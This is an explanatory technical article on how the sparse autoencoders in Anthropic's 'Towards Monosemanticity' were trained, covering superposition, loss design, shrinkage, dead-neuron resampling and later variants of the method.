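# How the sparse autoencoders in "Towards Monosemanticity" were trained

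## The one-layer transformer and the activations taken from it

A sparse autoencoder is a neural network with one hidden layer, trained to reproduce its input while keeping most of its hidden units at zero. In interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks, the input is the activity of another network. Researchers hope that each hidden unit will represent one thing a person can recognise. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) applied this method to a very small language model at the AI company Anthropic. They studied a layer of 512 neurons and extracted between 512 and 131,072 "features" from it, depending on the size of the autoencoder. They mostly analysed a run with 4,096 features.

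The language model is a transformer, which turns each token (a word or a piece of one) into a vector, or list of numbers, and updates the vector in steps before using it to predict the next token. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the residual stream, because every layer reads from it and adds its result back. Attention layers move information between tokens, while multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers process each token separately. An MLP layer multiplies the token's vector by a matrix to get one number per neuron, sets the negative numbers to zero (a function called ReLU), and multiplies the result by a second matrix to get what it adds to the stream. The numbers after the ReLU form the activation vector.

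Elhage and colleagues had made progress in understanding tiny transformers by leaving out the MLP layers, since much of an attention-only model can be rewritten without reference to its hidden states. This approach doesn't work for models with an MLP layer. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues therefore studied a transformer with one attention layer and one MLP layer, which they called "the simplest language model we profoundly don't understand".

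### Superposition and dictionaries

Many neurons in an MLP layer are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. One neuron in the Anthropic model responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. This makes it hard to interpret the layer in the natural way, one neuron at a time. Vision researchers had met the problem earlier. In the image classifier Inception v1, a single neuron responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues found that single neurons seemed no easier to interpret than random combinations of neurons, as the essay *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* recounts.

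One possible cause is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction across many neurons. A space of 512 dimensions has room for only 512 directions at exact right angles to each other, but far more at nearly right angles. The slight overlap between these directions causes interference, meaning that one active feature makes others look slightly active too. If features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs, they are seldom active together, so there is little interference.

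*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated superposition in small networks trained on artificial data. In one experiment, a network had to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were present all the time, it represented only the two most important. When they were sparse, it represented more than two, with some overlap between them. The experimenters knew the true features because they had made them. Nobody has such a list for a language model, so superposition there remains a hypothesis, though a well-supported one.

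If it holds, an activation vector **x** has a simple form:

**x** ≈ **b** + Σᵢ fᵢ(**x**) **d**ᵢ

Here **b** is a fixed bias vector, each **d**ᵢ is a unit vector in the direction of feature i, and fᵢ(**x**) is how strongly that feature is active on this token, which is zero for most features. Finding the directions and strengths from the activation vectors alone is a long-standing problem called sparse dictionary learning. In the run with 4,096 features, each token has 4,096 unknown strengths but only 512 known numbers, so there are infinitely many solutions even if the directions are known. Only the requirement that nearly all the strengths be zero narrows them down, and finding the sparsest solution exactly is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm does it efficiently in general.

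### Why a sparse autoencoder

"Toy Models of Superposition" also proposed training models without superposition from the start, instead of taking a finished model apart. In its toy networks, a penalty on the hidden activations easily removed superposition but raised the loss. Elhage and colleagues expected that superposition could be removed from real networks too, but that they would perform much worse. Bricken and colleagues would have accepted that, since even a weak model with monosemantic neurons would have been useful for research.

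Experiments by co-author Brian Chen changed their minds. He trained models in which neurons typically fired one at a time, which rules out superposition, and the neurons were still polysemantic. A small calculation for a model with a single neuron, either on or off, shows why. Each input contains exactly one of four equally common features, A, B, C or D, and each feature has its own correct next token. Language models train on cross-entropy loss, the average negative logarithm of the probability they gave to the correct token.

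If the neuron fires only for A, the model predicts the right token with certainty on a quarter of the inputs, where the loss is zero. On the rest, the best it can do is spread its prediction evenly over the other three tokens, for a loss of ln 3. The average loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron instead fires for both A and B, two tokens remain possible whether or not it fires, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favours the polysemantic neuron, even though a single neuron that either fires or doesn't involves no superposition.

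The result depends on the features being equally common. An on-off neuron carries the most information when it is on half the time, so if A made up half the data, a neuron for A alone would carry as much information as any other. Few features of language are nearly that common. Also, 512 neurons that fire one at a time can sort tokens into only 512 groups, so if text has more than 512 features that are useful for prediction, some groups will contain several.

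Bricken and colleagues concluded that no architectural change would make a language model fully monosemantic (each neuron responding to one thing) as long as it trains on cross-entropy. Models that train on mean squared error, such as the autoencoder, need not have this problem.

Later work has made progress with this approach, but has not produced a model that can be understood neuron by neuron. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI set almost all of a model's weights to zero, whereas the Anthropic group had concentrated on activations. The parts of their models that carry out simple coding tasks were roughly 16 times smaller than in ordinary models of equal loss. Some, but not all, of the neurons and channels they checked were exactly monosemantic, and such models are extremely inefficient to train. In *Individual Parameters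 in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) removed single weights, had a language model write a rule for when each one matters, and tested the rules on fresh text. By their strictest count, 15% and 9.6% of the nonzero weights passed in two sparse models, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two dense ones.

Established dictionary-learning algorithms for decomposing an ordinary model work out the feature strengths for each data point by repeated optimisation or greedy search. Bricken and colleagues tried several and reported trouble with overfitting. They also doubted that these methods would scale to the billions of examples they thought necessary. Another concern was that such algorithms might be "too strong", recovering features from the activations that the transformer itself cannot read. A sparse autoencoder computes its feature strengths with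 one matrix multiplication and a ReLU, much as an MLP layer does, so a layer of the model could plausibly pick out the same features. This is a reason to prefer the sparse autoencoder, but it does not guarantee that the model uses the features the autoencoder finds.

Coates and Ng in 2011 and Makhzani and Frey in 2014 had already trained sparse autoencoders directly on images, according to the primer in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025). Sharkey, Braun and Millidge (2022), at the AI company Conjecture, then applied the method to superposition in *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*. They made artificial activations from known features, with twice as many features as dimensions. A plain autoencoder with a sparsity penalty recovered those features, which slightly surprised them. Their results on a small language model were inconclusive.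 Bricken and colleagues describe that model as having one layer, but it had six according to the original report. Trenton Bricken commented on the report and, according to the replication *Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models*, reproduced the artificial-data result at Anthropic.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, published shortly before the Anthropic paper, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) applied the approach to two public models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M. They worked mainly on the residual stream and had mixed success with MLP layers. Bricken and colleagues credit the Conjecture group with concentrating on sparse autoencoders while Bricken's team was still treating them as one of several approaches.

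### The transformer

The Anthropic model has one attention block followed by one MLP block. Its residual stream has 128 dimensions and its MLP has 512 ReLU neurons, the usual ratio of four to one. *Comparing Anthropic's Dictionary Learning to Ours*, by a co-author of the Cunningham paper, estimates that the model has about 13 million parameters if the vocabulary holds some 50,000 tokens. Nearly all of them are in the tables that turn tokens into vectors and back, and the attention and MLP blocks have only about 200,000. The largest autoencoder, with 131,072 features, needs about 134 million weights, ten times as many as the whole transformer.

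Bricken and colleagues trained the model on 100 billion tokens of the Pile, a public text dataset they chose over Anthropic's internal data so that others could reproduce the work. This is far more text than a model this small needs for efficient training. They used this much because they hypothesised that very long training might lead the model to cleaner representations in superposition, and because training a one-layer model takes little compute.

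Saving compute was also part of the reason for using only one layer. A small model probably has fewer true features, so a small dictionary might cover them, and small dictionaries are quick to train, which helps when searching for good settings. A single layer also makes a feature's effect on the output easier to analyse, because only a normalisation step and a final matrix follow the MLP. Doubling a feature's activation therefore roughly doubles what it adds to the score of each possible next token, and the researchers could directly compute which tokens a feature makes more likely.

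That last convenience has a drawback, which *Towards Monosemanticity* acknowledges in a footnote. If the layer affects the output almost linearly, the model is more likely than usual to represent features as directions, and the results may be less likely to hold for deeper models. The paper cites work on multilayer models by Cunningham's group and others as some reassurance. Stronger reassurance came the following May, when Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) extracted interpretable features from Claude 3 Sonnet, a production model, in *Scaling Monosemanticity*.

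"Towards Monosemanticity" trained the transformer twice, with the same settings and data but different random starting weights, and named the copies A and B. It then trained matching autoencoders on both, using activations from different tokens for each. A feature that appears in both does not depend on one particular set of random starting weights. For example, a feature for Arabic script in A has a counterpart in B, and their activations have a correlation of 0.91 over about 41 million tokens.

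However, A and B learned from the same text, so their agreement cannot show whether a feature belongs to the model or only to the data. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) reported broadly similar autoencoder quality scores for trained transformers and untrained ones with random weights. The better evidence in the Anthropic paper is causal. When the researchers subtracted the Arabic feature from the activations, the model became worse at predicting Arabic script, even though the autoencoder had no access to the model's output during training.

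### Ten billion activation vectors

To make the autoencoder's training data, Bricken and colleagues ran the transformer over 40 million contexts (stretches of text) from the Pile and collected the activation vector at every token. They kept the vectors at 250 sampled tokens per context, for a total of 10 billion vectors of 512 numbers each. At two bytes per number, these would fill about ten terabytes. They then shuffled the vectors across contexts, because tokens from one document tend to share features and an unshuffled batch could come largely from a single document, such as a legal contract.

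The researchers trained the autoencoder for 1 million steps on batches of 8,192 vectors, a total of 8.192 billion vectors, or about 82% of the dataset. They sampled without replacement, so no vector was used twice, which they describe as important for optimal results. They also list repeated passes over the data and too many tokens from each context among the factors that affect how many autoencoder neurons stop firing altogether.

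Cunningham and colleagues, by contrast, trained on 5 to 50 million vectors and made one to three passes over them, which took less than an hour on a single GPU. The difference could matter for rare features. Elhage and colleagues point out in their toy-models paper that language models have information about people whose names presumably occur less than once in a million tokens. A feature active on one token in a million would appear about 8,000 times in the Anthropic training run but only ten times in 10 million vectors, which is very little data for learning its direction.

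Bricken and colleagues put scale first among the principles they found important, and reported that, in their subjective judgement, more data made the features "sharper" and more interpretable. Looking back at the Conjecture report, Sharkey also strongly suspected that its disappointing language-model results came from too little training, but this is an impression too. The comparison with Cunningham's group doesn't isolate the effect of data either. Their autoencoders used the same weights for encoding and decoding and had no remedy for neurons that stopped firing, and their transformers were deeper. Any of these differences could have contributed to their trouble with MLP layers.

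## The autoencoder, its loss and its constraints

The autoencoder that Bricken and colleagues trained on these vectors consists of two matrices and two bias vectors. Let n be the length of an activation vector, which is 512, and m the number of autoencoder neurons, which is 4,096 in the main run, called A/1. The encoder matrix **E** has m rows and n columns, and the decoder matrix **D** has n rows and m columns. The encoder bias **c** has m entries and the decoder bias **b** has n. For an activation vector **x**, the autoencoder computes the feature activations **f** and then the reconstruction **x̂**:

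**f** = ReLU(**E**(**x** − **b**) + **c**)

**x̂** = **Df** + **b**

The encoder subtracts the decoder bias from the vector, multiplies the result by its matrix, adds its own bias and applies the ReLU. The decoder then sums the feature directions **d**ᵢ, weighted by their activations, and adds the decoder bias back. These directions are the columns of **D** and form the dictionary.

Training minimises the average of this loss over the activation vectors:

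‖**x** − **x̂**‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ

The first term of the loss is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the L1 penalty, which is the sum of the feature activations multiplied by a constant λ, the L1 coefficient. The penalty is meant to lower L0, the average number of features active on a token. L0 is a count and has no useful gradient for training, so the loss uses the sum of the activations instead. A higher λ generally gives sparser activations and a worse reconstruction.

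### What a given λ means

The paper's loss formula sums the squared errors over all 512 entries of the vector, but the text below it describes the error as "a mean over each vector element" and the penalty as a sum. Dividing the error by 512 changes the balance between error and penalty as much as multiplying λ by 512 would. If the researchers averaged the error, the λ of 0.004 in the largest run, A/5, corresponds to about 2.05 in the printed formula.

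Both versions of the error appear in later papers. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) attributes a summed error to the Anthropic paper, while *Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs* (Wright and Sharkey, 2024) divides the error by the length of the vector. Anyone copying a value of λ between codebases needs to know which version it was chosen for.

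The sizes of the feature activations suggest that the Anthropic group averaged the error rather than summing it. The Arabic-script feature in A/1, a run in the same fixed-λ series as A/5, reaches activations above 5. If no other feature could replace it, leaving out an activation of 5 would add 25 to a summed error, while keeping it would add a penalty of only 0.02, so λ would do very little to keep features off. With an averaged error, leaving it out would add about 0.05, which is comparable to the penalty.

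### Biases, encoder weights and column lengths

Bricken and colleagues made several changes to a standard autoencoder. They say theory and experiments support these changes, but they published no rigorous comparisons with and without each one, because they made the changes at different times and the changes could interact. Instead, they offer intuition and anecdotal evidence, and list the changes in rough order of importance.

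The autoencoder subtracts a pre-encoder bias, **b**, from each activation vector before encoding it. Activation vectors that have passed through a ReLU contain no negative numbers, so their average is not zero, and without the bias some features would have to be active all the time just to represent that average. The researchers tied this bias to the one at the output and initialized it to the geometric median of the data, the point with the smallest total distance to all the vectors. Outliers affect the geometric median less than they affect the mean.

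The evidence for this bias comes from artificial data with a known number of features. In an earlier note on the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's interpretability group projected sparse vectors into 32 dimensions, learned dictionaries of various sizes, and plotted the reconstruction error against a measure of total information. The curve of solutions "bounced" when the dictionary had as many features as the data. On toy problems that included a bias, the bounce appeared only after the researchers added a learned bias at both ends of the autoencoder.

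The pre-encoder bias **b** is algebraically redundant. **E**(**x** − **b**) + **c** equals **Ex** + (**c** − **Eb**), so the encoder bias **c** could absorb it, and any benefit must come from its effect on training. In *Gemma Scope 2 Technical Paper*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) train autoencoders for Google's Gemma 3 models with this bias, then fold it into the encoder. The Anthropic group had dropped the bias by April 2024, two months after linking it to an odd similarity among rarely firing autoencoder neurons.

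"Towards Monosemanticity" also left the encoder and decoder weights untied. Many autoencoders with one hidden layer use the transpose of the decoder matrix as the encoder, so they use the same direction to detect a feature and to reconstruct it. Tying the weights this way causes problems when two features have similar directions. If their cosine similarity is 0.8 (1 would mean the same direction), an activation of 1 in the second feature also gives the first feature's neuron an input of 0.8. A negative bias can cancel this input, but it also reduces the neuron's response to its own feature by 0.8.

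An untied encoder vector can instead be perpendicular to the second feature's direction. It then gives 0 for the second feature and, if it is long enough, still gives 1 for its own. In this example, its cosine similarity to its own decoder column is only 0.6, so it must be about 1.7 times as long as a tied one, which amplifies interference from other directions.

Bricken and colleagues saw this kind of tilt in A/1, which has three features for base64, a way of writing binary data as text. Their decoder columns are close together, while their encoder vectors point further apart. In a replication by the external researcher Neel Nanda, the median cosine similarity between a feature's encoder and decoder vectors was only 0.5. These observations show that untied weights do diverge in training, but not how much worse a tied autoencoder would have been. Some researchers still prefer tying. *Aligning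 Sentence Embeddings to Human Concepts via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) does so to make training more stable and the features more coherent.

The remaining constraint, that every decoder column has length 1, prevents training from lowering the penalty without making the activations any sparser. Halving a feature's encoder weights and bias halves its activation, and doubling its decoder column then keeps the reconstruction the same. The squared error doesn't change, but the penalty for that feature falls by half. Without the constraint, training could repeat this until the penalty was close to zero.

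The simplest way to impose the constraint is to rescale each column to length 1 after every training step, and the Anthropic group did this at first. But rescaling interacts badly with Adam, the optimiser they used. Adam keeps running averages of each weight's gradient and squared gradient, and uses them to set the direction and size of the next step. Part of a column's gradient is parallel to the column and only changes its length, which the rescaling then undoes. This part still enters Adam's averages and distorts later steps. It also tends to push in the same direction at every step, because the loophole drives training towards longer columns.

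Bricken and colleagues solved this by removing the part of the gradient parallel to each column before passing the gradient to Adam. For a column **d** with gradient **g**, they replaced **g** with **g** − (**g**·**d**)**d**. They report a "small but real reduction in total loss". McDougall and colleagues do the same and also rescale the columns after every update, even though their penalty counts active features and so can't be lowered by shrinking the activations and lengthening the columns. For them, the constraint mainly fixes the scale of the activations.

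### Shrinkage and the tanh penalty

The L1 penalty makes feature activations smaller than they should be, even when the column lengths are fixed. This problem is known as shrinkage. Suppose a feature of true size a overlaps with no other active feature, and the decoder has learned its direction exactly. If its activation is f, the loss with a summed error is (a − f)² + λf. The slope with respect to f is −2(a − f) + λ, which is zero at f = a − λ/2. If the error is averaged over n components instead, the loss is (a − f)²/n + λf, and the best activation is a − nλ/2. Where these values are negative, the best activation is zero.

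For n = 512 and λ = 0.004, every activation is too small by 0.002 if the error is summed, and by 1.024 if it is averaged. These figures follow from the formulas, but Bricken and colleagues don't report them. With an averaged error, a feature of true size 5 loses about a fifth of its activation, and one of size 1 disappears.

Wright and Sharkey, who published a similar derivation, measured the effect in autoencoders trained on the residual stream of Pythia-70M. In all but the last layer, reconstructions averaged less than 90% of the length of the original vectors. They then froze the encoder and retrained the decoder without a penalty, adding an adjustable scale for each feature. This cut the squared error by 9% and closed 24% of the gap in perplexity, a measure of how well the language model predicts text. Retraining the encoder too, though simpler, drastically reduced sparsity.

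Their results only partly fit the formula. Weak features lost a larger share of their activation, as it predicts. But frequent features needed more scaling up, while the formula predicts that how often a feature fires makes no difference. Real features overlap, so the calculation for an isolated feature is only a first approximation.

The length of a reconstruction is also an imperfect measure of shrinkage. Rajamanoharan and colleagues point out that an inexact reconstruction is shorter than the original on average even when it has no systematic bias. They instead measured shrinkage by finding the rescaling of the output that would minimise the error. They still found shrinkage on the MLP neurons of a one-layer model similar to Anthropic's, and it grew worse as λ increased.

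Their remedy, the gated autoencoder, separates deciding whether a feature is active from estimating how active it is, and penalises only the first. It removed the shrinkage and needed about half as many active features for a comparable reconstruction. When they corrected only the sizes of the activations in an ordinary autoencoder, they got just a small part of this improvement. The L1 penalty had apparently also led the autoencoder to learn worse directions, which rescaling the activations cannot fix.

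In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (February 2024), a series of informal research notes, Jermyn, Templeton and colleagues tried to fix the penalty itself. They replaced the penalty on an activation f with (A/B) tanh(Bf), where A and B are constants. Near zero, this function has a slope of A, so it discourages small activations just as an L1 penalty would. For large activations it is nearly flat, so making them slightly smaller barely reduces the loss.

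At a given L0, autoencoders trained with the tanh penalty preserved more of the transformer's performance than those trained with L1, often by a wide margin. But their features were much harder to interpret. Many more of them fired frequently, and the most frequent were active on over 10% of tokens. The group varied both constants and made small changes to the architecture, but neither solved the problem. One idea was that L1's pressure on strong activations helps by suppressing these frequent features, but a high enough tanh penalty should then have eliminated them too, and it didn't. The group set the approach aside.

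### Dictionary size

An autoencoder has 2mn + m + n parameters, almost all of them in the two matrices. With n fixed at 512, its size therefore grows in proportion to the number of features. The runs A/0 to A/5 keep λ fixed and increase the dictionary size, or the expansion factor, which is m divided by n. Four of them illustrate the range:

| Run | Features | Expansion factor | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
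| A/0 | 512 | 1 | 0.5 million |
| A/1 | 4,096 | 8 | 4.2 million |
| A/2 | 16,384 | 32 | 16.8 million |
| A/5 | 131,072 | 256 | 134.3 million |

Larger dictionaries split some features of smaller ones into several narrower features, as well as adding unrelated ones. Bricken and colleagues call this feature splitting. For example, A/0 has one feature for base64, A/1 has three and A/2 has many more. Of the three in A/1, one fires mainly on letters, another on digits, and the third on base64 that encodes ordinary text. Bricken and colleagues conjecture that there is an ideal set of features, many of them in tight clusters, and that a small dictionary covers each cluster with a few broader features. If so, the exact dictionary size matters less than it might seem.

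The loss may contribute to splitting. Suppose a token has two features at right angles, such as "the" and "physics text", each with an activation of 1. Two columns, one for each feature, give a penalty of 2λ. A single column for "the in physics text", pointing halfway between them, needs an activation of √2, so the penalty is only about 1.41λ. If the dictionary has room for the combined feature, the L1 penalty favours it whether or not the transformer represents it as a single feature. Bricken and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty may push too far towards sparsity in this way, but they think many such combinations are real, because a transformer can make sharper predictions with a feature for the combination than by adding up two separate effects.

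A related problem is feature absorption, in which a general feature fails to fire when a more specific one does. In *Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs*, experiments with known features produced absorption when the features occurred together. When they occurred together only sometimes, the result depended on the strength of the sparsity penalty.

### Later versions of the loss

Anthropic's group published a new recipe in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (April 2024). What they considered the most important change was to let decoder columns have any length and include that length in the penalty:

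‖**x** − **x̂**‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ ‖**d**ᵢ‖

Halving an activation and doubling its column now leaves the penalty unchanged, so the columns no longer need a constraint and the gradients no longer need correcting. After training, the researchers rescale the columns to length 1 and adjust the encoder to match, which makes the features easier to analyse without changing the output.

They also changed the initialization. Both matrices had previously started from the default random weights in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library. Now the decoder columns start in random directions with a small fixed length, typically around 0.1, and the encoder starts as the decoder's transpose, although the two can diverge during training. Both biases start at zero. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* reports experiments on images of handwritten digits that combined this tied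 initialization with unit-length columns and a penalty on large weights. Autoencoders trained from different random seeds then learned much more similar features.

The new recipe multiplies all the activation vectors by one constant so that their average length is √n, which makes values of λ comparable between models of different sizes. During training, λ starts at zero and rises steadily to its default of 5 over the first 5% of steps. This gives features time to develop useful directions before the full penalty applies. With 131,072 features on the MLP layer of a one-layer model, an average of 100 features were active per token at λ = 2, 39 at λ = 5 and 20 at λ = 10. The normalised squared errors at these three values were 0.03, 0.07 and 0.13.

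Shrinkage remained, and the group listed it as an area for improvement. By the earlier calculation, an isolated feature's activation shrinks by λ/2, or 2.5 at the default setting, compared with an average vector length of about 22.6 for this MLP layer. The group also warned that it had aimed only to lower the loss, which isn't the same as making features more useful, and that it hadn't tested every change separately.

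Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (January 2025) used the tanh penalty again, together with a new activation function, JumpReLU. JumpReLU outputs zero for inputs below a threshold and leaves larger inputs unchanged. Each feature has its own threshold, which is set during training. Unlike a negative bias, JumpReLU can therefore filter out weak interference without reducing strong activations. Because the output jumps at the threshold, training has to use an approximate gradient there.

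The new penalty for each feature is proportional to tanh(4fᵢ‖**d**ᵢ‖), which reaches 99.9% of its maximum when fᵢ‖**d**ᵢ‖ is 1. Beyond that point, the penalty is nearly the same however strongly a feature is active, so the total is roughly proportional to the number of active features. The group now raises the penalty's coefficient throughout training instead of only during the first 5%. They also set the initial encoder biases so that about 10,000 features are active on each vector, and add a small penalty that pushes features that don't fire back towards firing. The update doesn't mention whether the overly frequent features seen in 2024 came back.

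McDougall and colleagues at Google address that problem directly. They also use JumpReLU, but penalise the squared difference between the number of active features and a chosen target. They add a second penalty for features that fire too often. According to *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, this penalty prevented high-frequency features from forming.

Chaudhry, Yano and Monod (2026), in *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders*, stay closer to the original loss. They give each feature its own L1 coefficient, which falls if the feature is regularly active and rises if it isn't, and add a small penalty on squared activations for stability. This is meant to keep the activations of regularly active features from shrinking, without using a discontinuous activation function.

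TopK autoencoders have no sparsity penalty. They keep the k largest activations for each vector and set the rest to zero, so k fixes L0 in advance and the loss is the reconstruction error alone. *Thinking vs. NoThinking* (2026), a study of reasoning in language models, uses this design to avoid shrinkage. The drawback is that an autoencoder neuron that never ranks among the top k receives no gradient from the reconstruction error, so it cannot recover (*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, 2026). Neurons in the original L1 autoencoder can get stuck similarly when their input to the ReLU is negative for every vector.

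## Neurons that stop firing, and how they were reset

Researchers call an autoencoder neuron dead if it doesn't fire on any of a large number of tokens. A dead neuron uses memory and computing time without helping the reconstruction. Bricken and colleagues found that some neurons died during training. The two principles they found most important were scale and resetting these neurons, which they called resampling.

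The loss function explains how a neuron dies. Let **r** = **x** − **x̂** be the residual, the part of the activation vector that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. With a summed error, the slope of the loss with respect to the activation of neuron i is λ − 2**r**·**d**ᵢ. Training therefore raises this activation only on inputs where **r**·**d**ᵢ is greater than λ/2. At the start, **d**ᵢ points in a random direction, which in 512 dimensions typically captures only about 4% of the length of **r**. On most inputs the penalty outweighs this, so training lowers the neuron's bias and encoder weights, and the neuron fires on fewer and fewer inputs.

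If a neuron stops firing before its decoder column has turned in a useful direction, it gets no more gradient. The ReLU has a slope of zero for negative inputs, so the neuron's encoder weights and bias don't change. The gradient of the decoder column is proportional to the neuron's activation, so it is zero too. Only a change elsewhere, such as in the decoder bias that all the neurons share, can make the neuron fire again.

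Bricken and colleagues list several things that seem to affect how many neurons die: too high a learning rate, too small a batch, redundant data, too many training steps, and the choice of optimiser. They give no measurements for these, though Trenton Bricken had already studied the optimiser's effect in *Sparse Distributed Memory is a Continual Learner* (2023), using networks that classify images.

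At each step, Adam divides its running average of a weight's gradient by the square root of its running average of the squared gradient. When a neuron stops firing, its gradient is zero but the averages are not, so Adam keeps moving the neuron's weights in an increasingly outdated direction. Bricken and his co-authors called this stale momentum. They thought most of the harm came when the neuron fired again and Adam took far too large a step.

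The size of that step follows from Adam's usual settings. A new gradient g contributes 10% of its value to the first average, but its square contributes only 0.1% to the second. If both averages have faded to almost nothing, the step is 0.1g/√(0.001g²) ≈ 3.2 times the learning rate, compared with one learning rate for a constant gradient. The first average then takes many steps to fade again, so this single gradient moves the weight by about 32 learning rates in total.

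When Bricken and his co-authors trained an ordinary ReLU network directly on small photographs, Adam and a similar optimiser, RMSProp, left up to 95% of its neurons dead. Plain gradient descent left none dead, with or without momentum. Rare features in language could cause the same problem in an autoencoder. A feature active on one token in a million appears in only about one batch in 122, even with 8,192 vectors per batch. Smaller batches would mean more training steps between appearances. The experiments don't show how many of the dead neurons in the Anthropic autoencoders had this cause, and Bricken and colleagues still trained those autoencoders with Adam.

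### Resampling

Their remedy was to give each dead neuron new weights, based on an input that the autoencoder reconstructs badly. The procedure has six steps:

1. At training steps 25,000, 50,000, 75,000 and 100,000, find the neurons that haven't fired in the previous 12,500 steps. This window covers about 102 million activation vectors, enough for a feature active on one token in a million to fire about 100 times. It is also half the gap between checks, so a neuron that has just been through a reset has 12,500 steps to settle before the next count begins.
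2. Compute the loss on 819,200 random inputs, the equivalent of 100 batches. This shows which kinds of input the autoencoder handles badly without a pass over the whole dataset.
3. Give each of these inputs a probability proportional to the square of its loss. An input with twice the loss of another is then four times as likely to be picked. Drawing at random also prevents all the dead neurons from going to the same few outliers.
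4. For each dead neuron, draw an input with these probabilities, scale it to length 1 and make it the neuron's decoder column. The neuron now stands for something that the autoencoder represents poorly.
5. Point the encoder vector in the same direction, with a length of 0.2 times the average for living neurons, and set the encoder bias to zero. The neuron should then fire weakly on similar inputs, so that it receives a gradient but hardly disturbs the other neurons. Bricken and colleagues describe this step as crucial.
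6. Reset Adam's running averages for every weight and bias that has changed. The old averages describe the gradients of the old weights and would distort the first updates to the new ones.

The new decoder column is a copy of the whole input, including the parts that other features already reconstruct, so training still has to turn it towards the part they miss. All four checks fall within the first tenth of the run, so a neuron that dies after step 100,000 is not reset.

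Bricken and colleagues report that resampling lowered the total loss and increased the number of probably interpretable features. They say it worked better than leaving dead neurons alone or giving them new random weights, but they published no figures for either comparison. Arthur Conmy later compared resampling with new random weights. Bricken and colleagues suggest that resampling may work by giving the network more chances to start from a promising direction. This would fit the "lottery ticket" hypothesis, which holds that training depends heavily on lucky initial weights.

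Each resampling caused a spike in the loss, and resampling too often made training diverge. Bricken and colleagues expected that better methods were possible.

### Feature density and the ultralow-density cluster

To judge a run quickly, the researchers looked at feature density, the fraction of tokens on which a feature is active. They plotted each autoencoder's densities in a histogram with a logarithmic scale, since common features can be thousands of times as frequent as rare ones. They checked how many features the autoencoder had found and how rare the rarest were. Wider autoencoders kept finding rarer features, which suggests that even the largest had not found every feature in the one-layer model.

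Ideally, every autoencoder neuron would be either meaningful or completely dead, but many of the histograms of feature density had two peaks. In the run A/16, one peak was at a density of about 10⁻⁵, meaning that a feature fired on about one token in 100,000, and the other was at about 10⁻⁷, or one in ten million. Bricken and colleagues called the first group the high-density cluster and the second the ultralow-density cluster. In their experience, almost all the features in the high-density cluster were interpretable, and almost none in the ultralow-density cluster were.

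Resampling has little effect on the ultralow-density cluster, because its neurons are not dead by the test in the first step. A neuron with a density of 10⁻⁷ fires about ten times in 102 million vectors, and a single firing prevents a reset. The number of dead neurons therefore understates how many of an autoencoder's neurons are useless.

In A/1, 168 of the 4,096 neurons did not fire on any of 100 million tokens. Another 292 fired on fewer than one token in a million and had other unusual properties. The researchers excluded both groups, 11% of the total, from their later analyses, so the interpretability measures they report for A/1 cover only the remaining 3,636 features.

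In small early experiments, density alone often separated the two clusters perfectly, but the clusters often overlapped in runs with many neurons and a high L1 coefficient. Bricken and colleagues added two more measurements for each neuron: its encoder bias, and the dot product of its encoder and decoder vectors. When they plotted the neurons on all three measurements, the high-density cluster was clearly separate. The dot product is a sensible test because a working feature has to detect roughly the same direction that it adds to the reconstruction. In a neuron that never became useful, the two vectors can be unrelated.

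### Nanda's replication and an explanation

In his replication, Neel Nanda trained an autoencoder on a public one-layer model with 2,048 MLP neurons, which uses GELU, a smooth alternative to ReLU. He found no dead neurons, but he also found an ultralow-density cluster, which contained about 60% of the autoencoder neurons. Removing these neurons lowered his reconstruction score only from 92% to 91%.

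Nanda's 60% and the 7% in A/1 are not directly comparable. Nanda used a density threshold of 10⁻⁴, a hundred times higher than the Anthropic group's, although his histogram also had two distinct peaks. He also reset rare neurons by simply giving them new random weights, which he thought might explain the difference.

Nearly all the neurons in Nanda's cluster had almost the same encoder direction. For 97.5% of them, the cosine similarity to the cluster's average was above 0.95, and on one input 95% of the cluster fired at once. Their decoder columns had no direction in common. When he trained a second autoencoder from a different random seed, the average encoder direction of its cluster had a cosine similarity of 0.96 to the first. This suggested that the direction reflected something in the transformer, but he couldn't work out what it meant. He then trained an autoencoder whose weights had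 to stay perpendicular to that direction, and it formed a new ultralow-density cluster around a different direction.

In February 2024, Anthropic's interpretability group proposed an explanation for the ultralow-density cluster. Some of the transformer's neurons are only weakly active across the whole dataset, and the autoencoder neurons in the cluster have almost all their encoder weight on these. Other autoencoder neurons have similar weights on the same transformer neurons, but also have large weights on others.

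The group hypothesizes that if an autoencoder neuron never learns a useful decoder direction, the gradient pushes its activation down whenever it fires, and its weights on most transformer neurons shrink towards zero. Its weights on weakly active transformer neurons can grow instead, because of the pre-encoder bias **b**. Suppose one of these transformer neurons always has an activation near 0.01, and its entry in **b** is 0.05. After the subtraction, the encoder receives about −0.04 from it on every token. An encoder weight of 10 on this input then contributes about −0.4, just as a negative bias would. Training can therefore suppress the autoencoder neuron both by lowering its actual bias and by increasing such weights.

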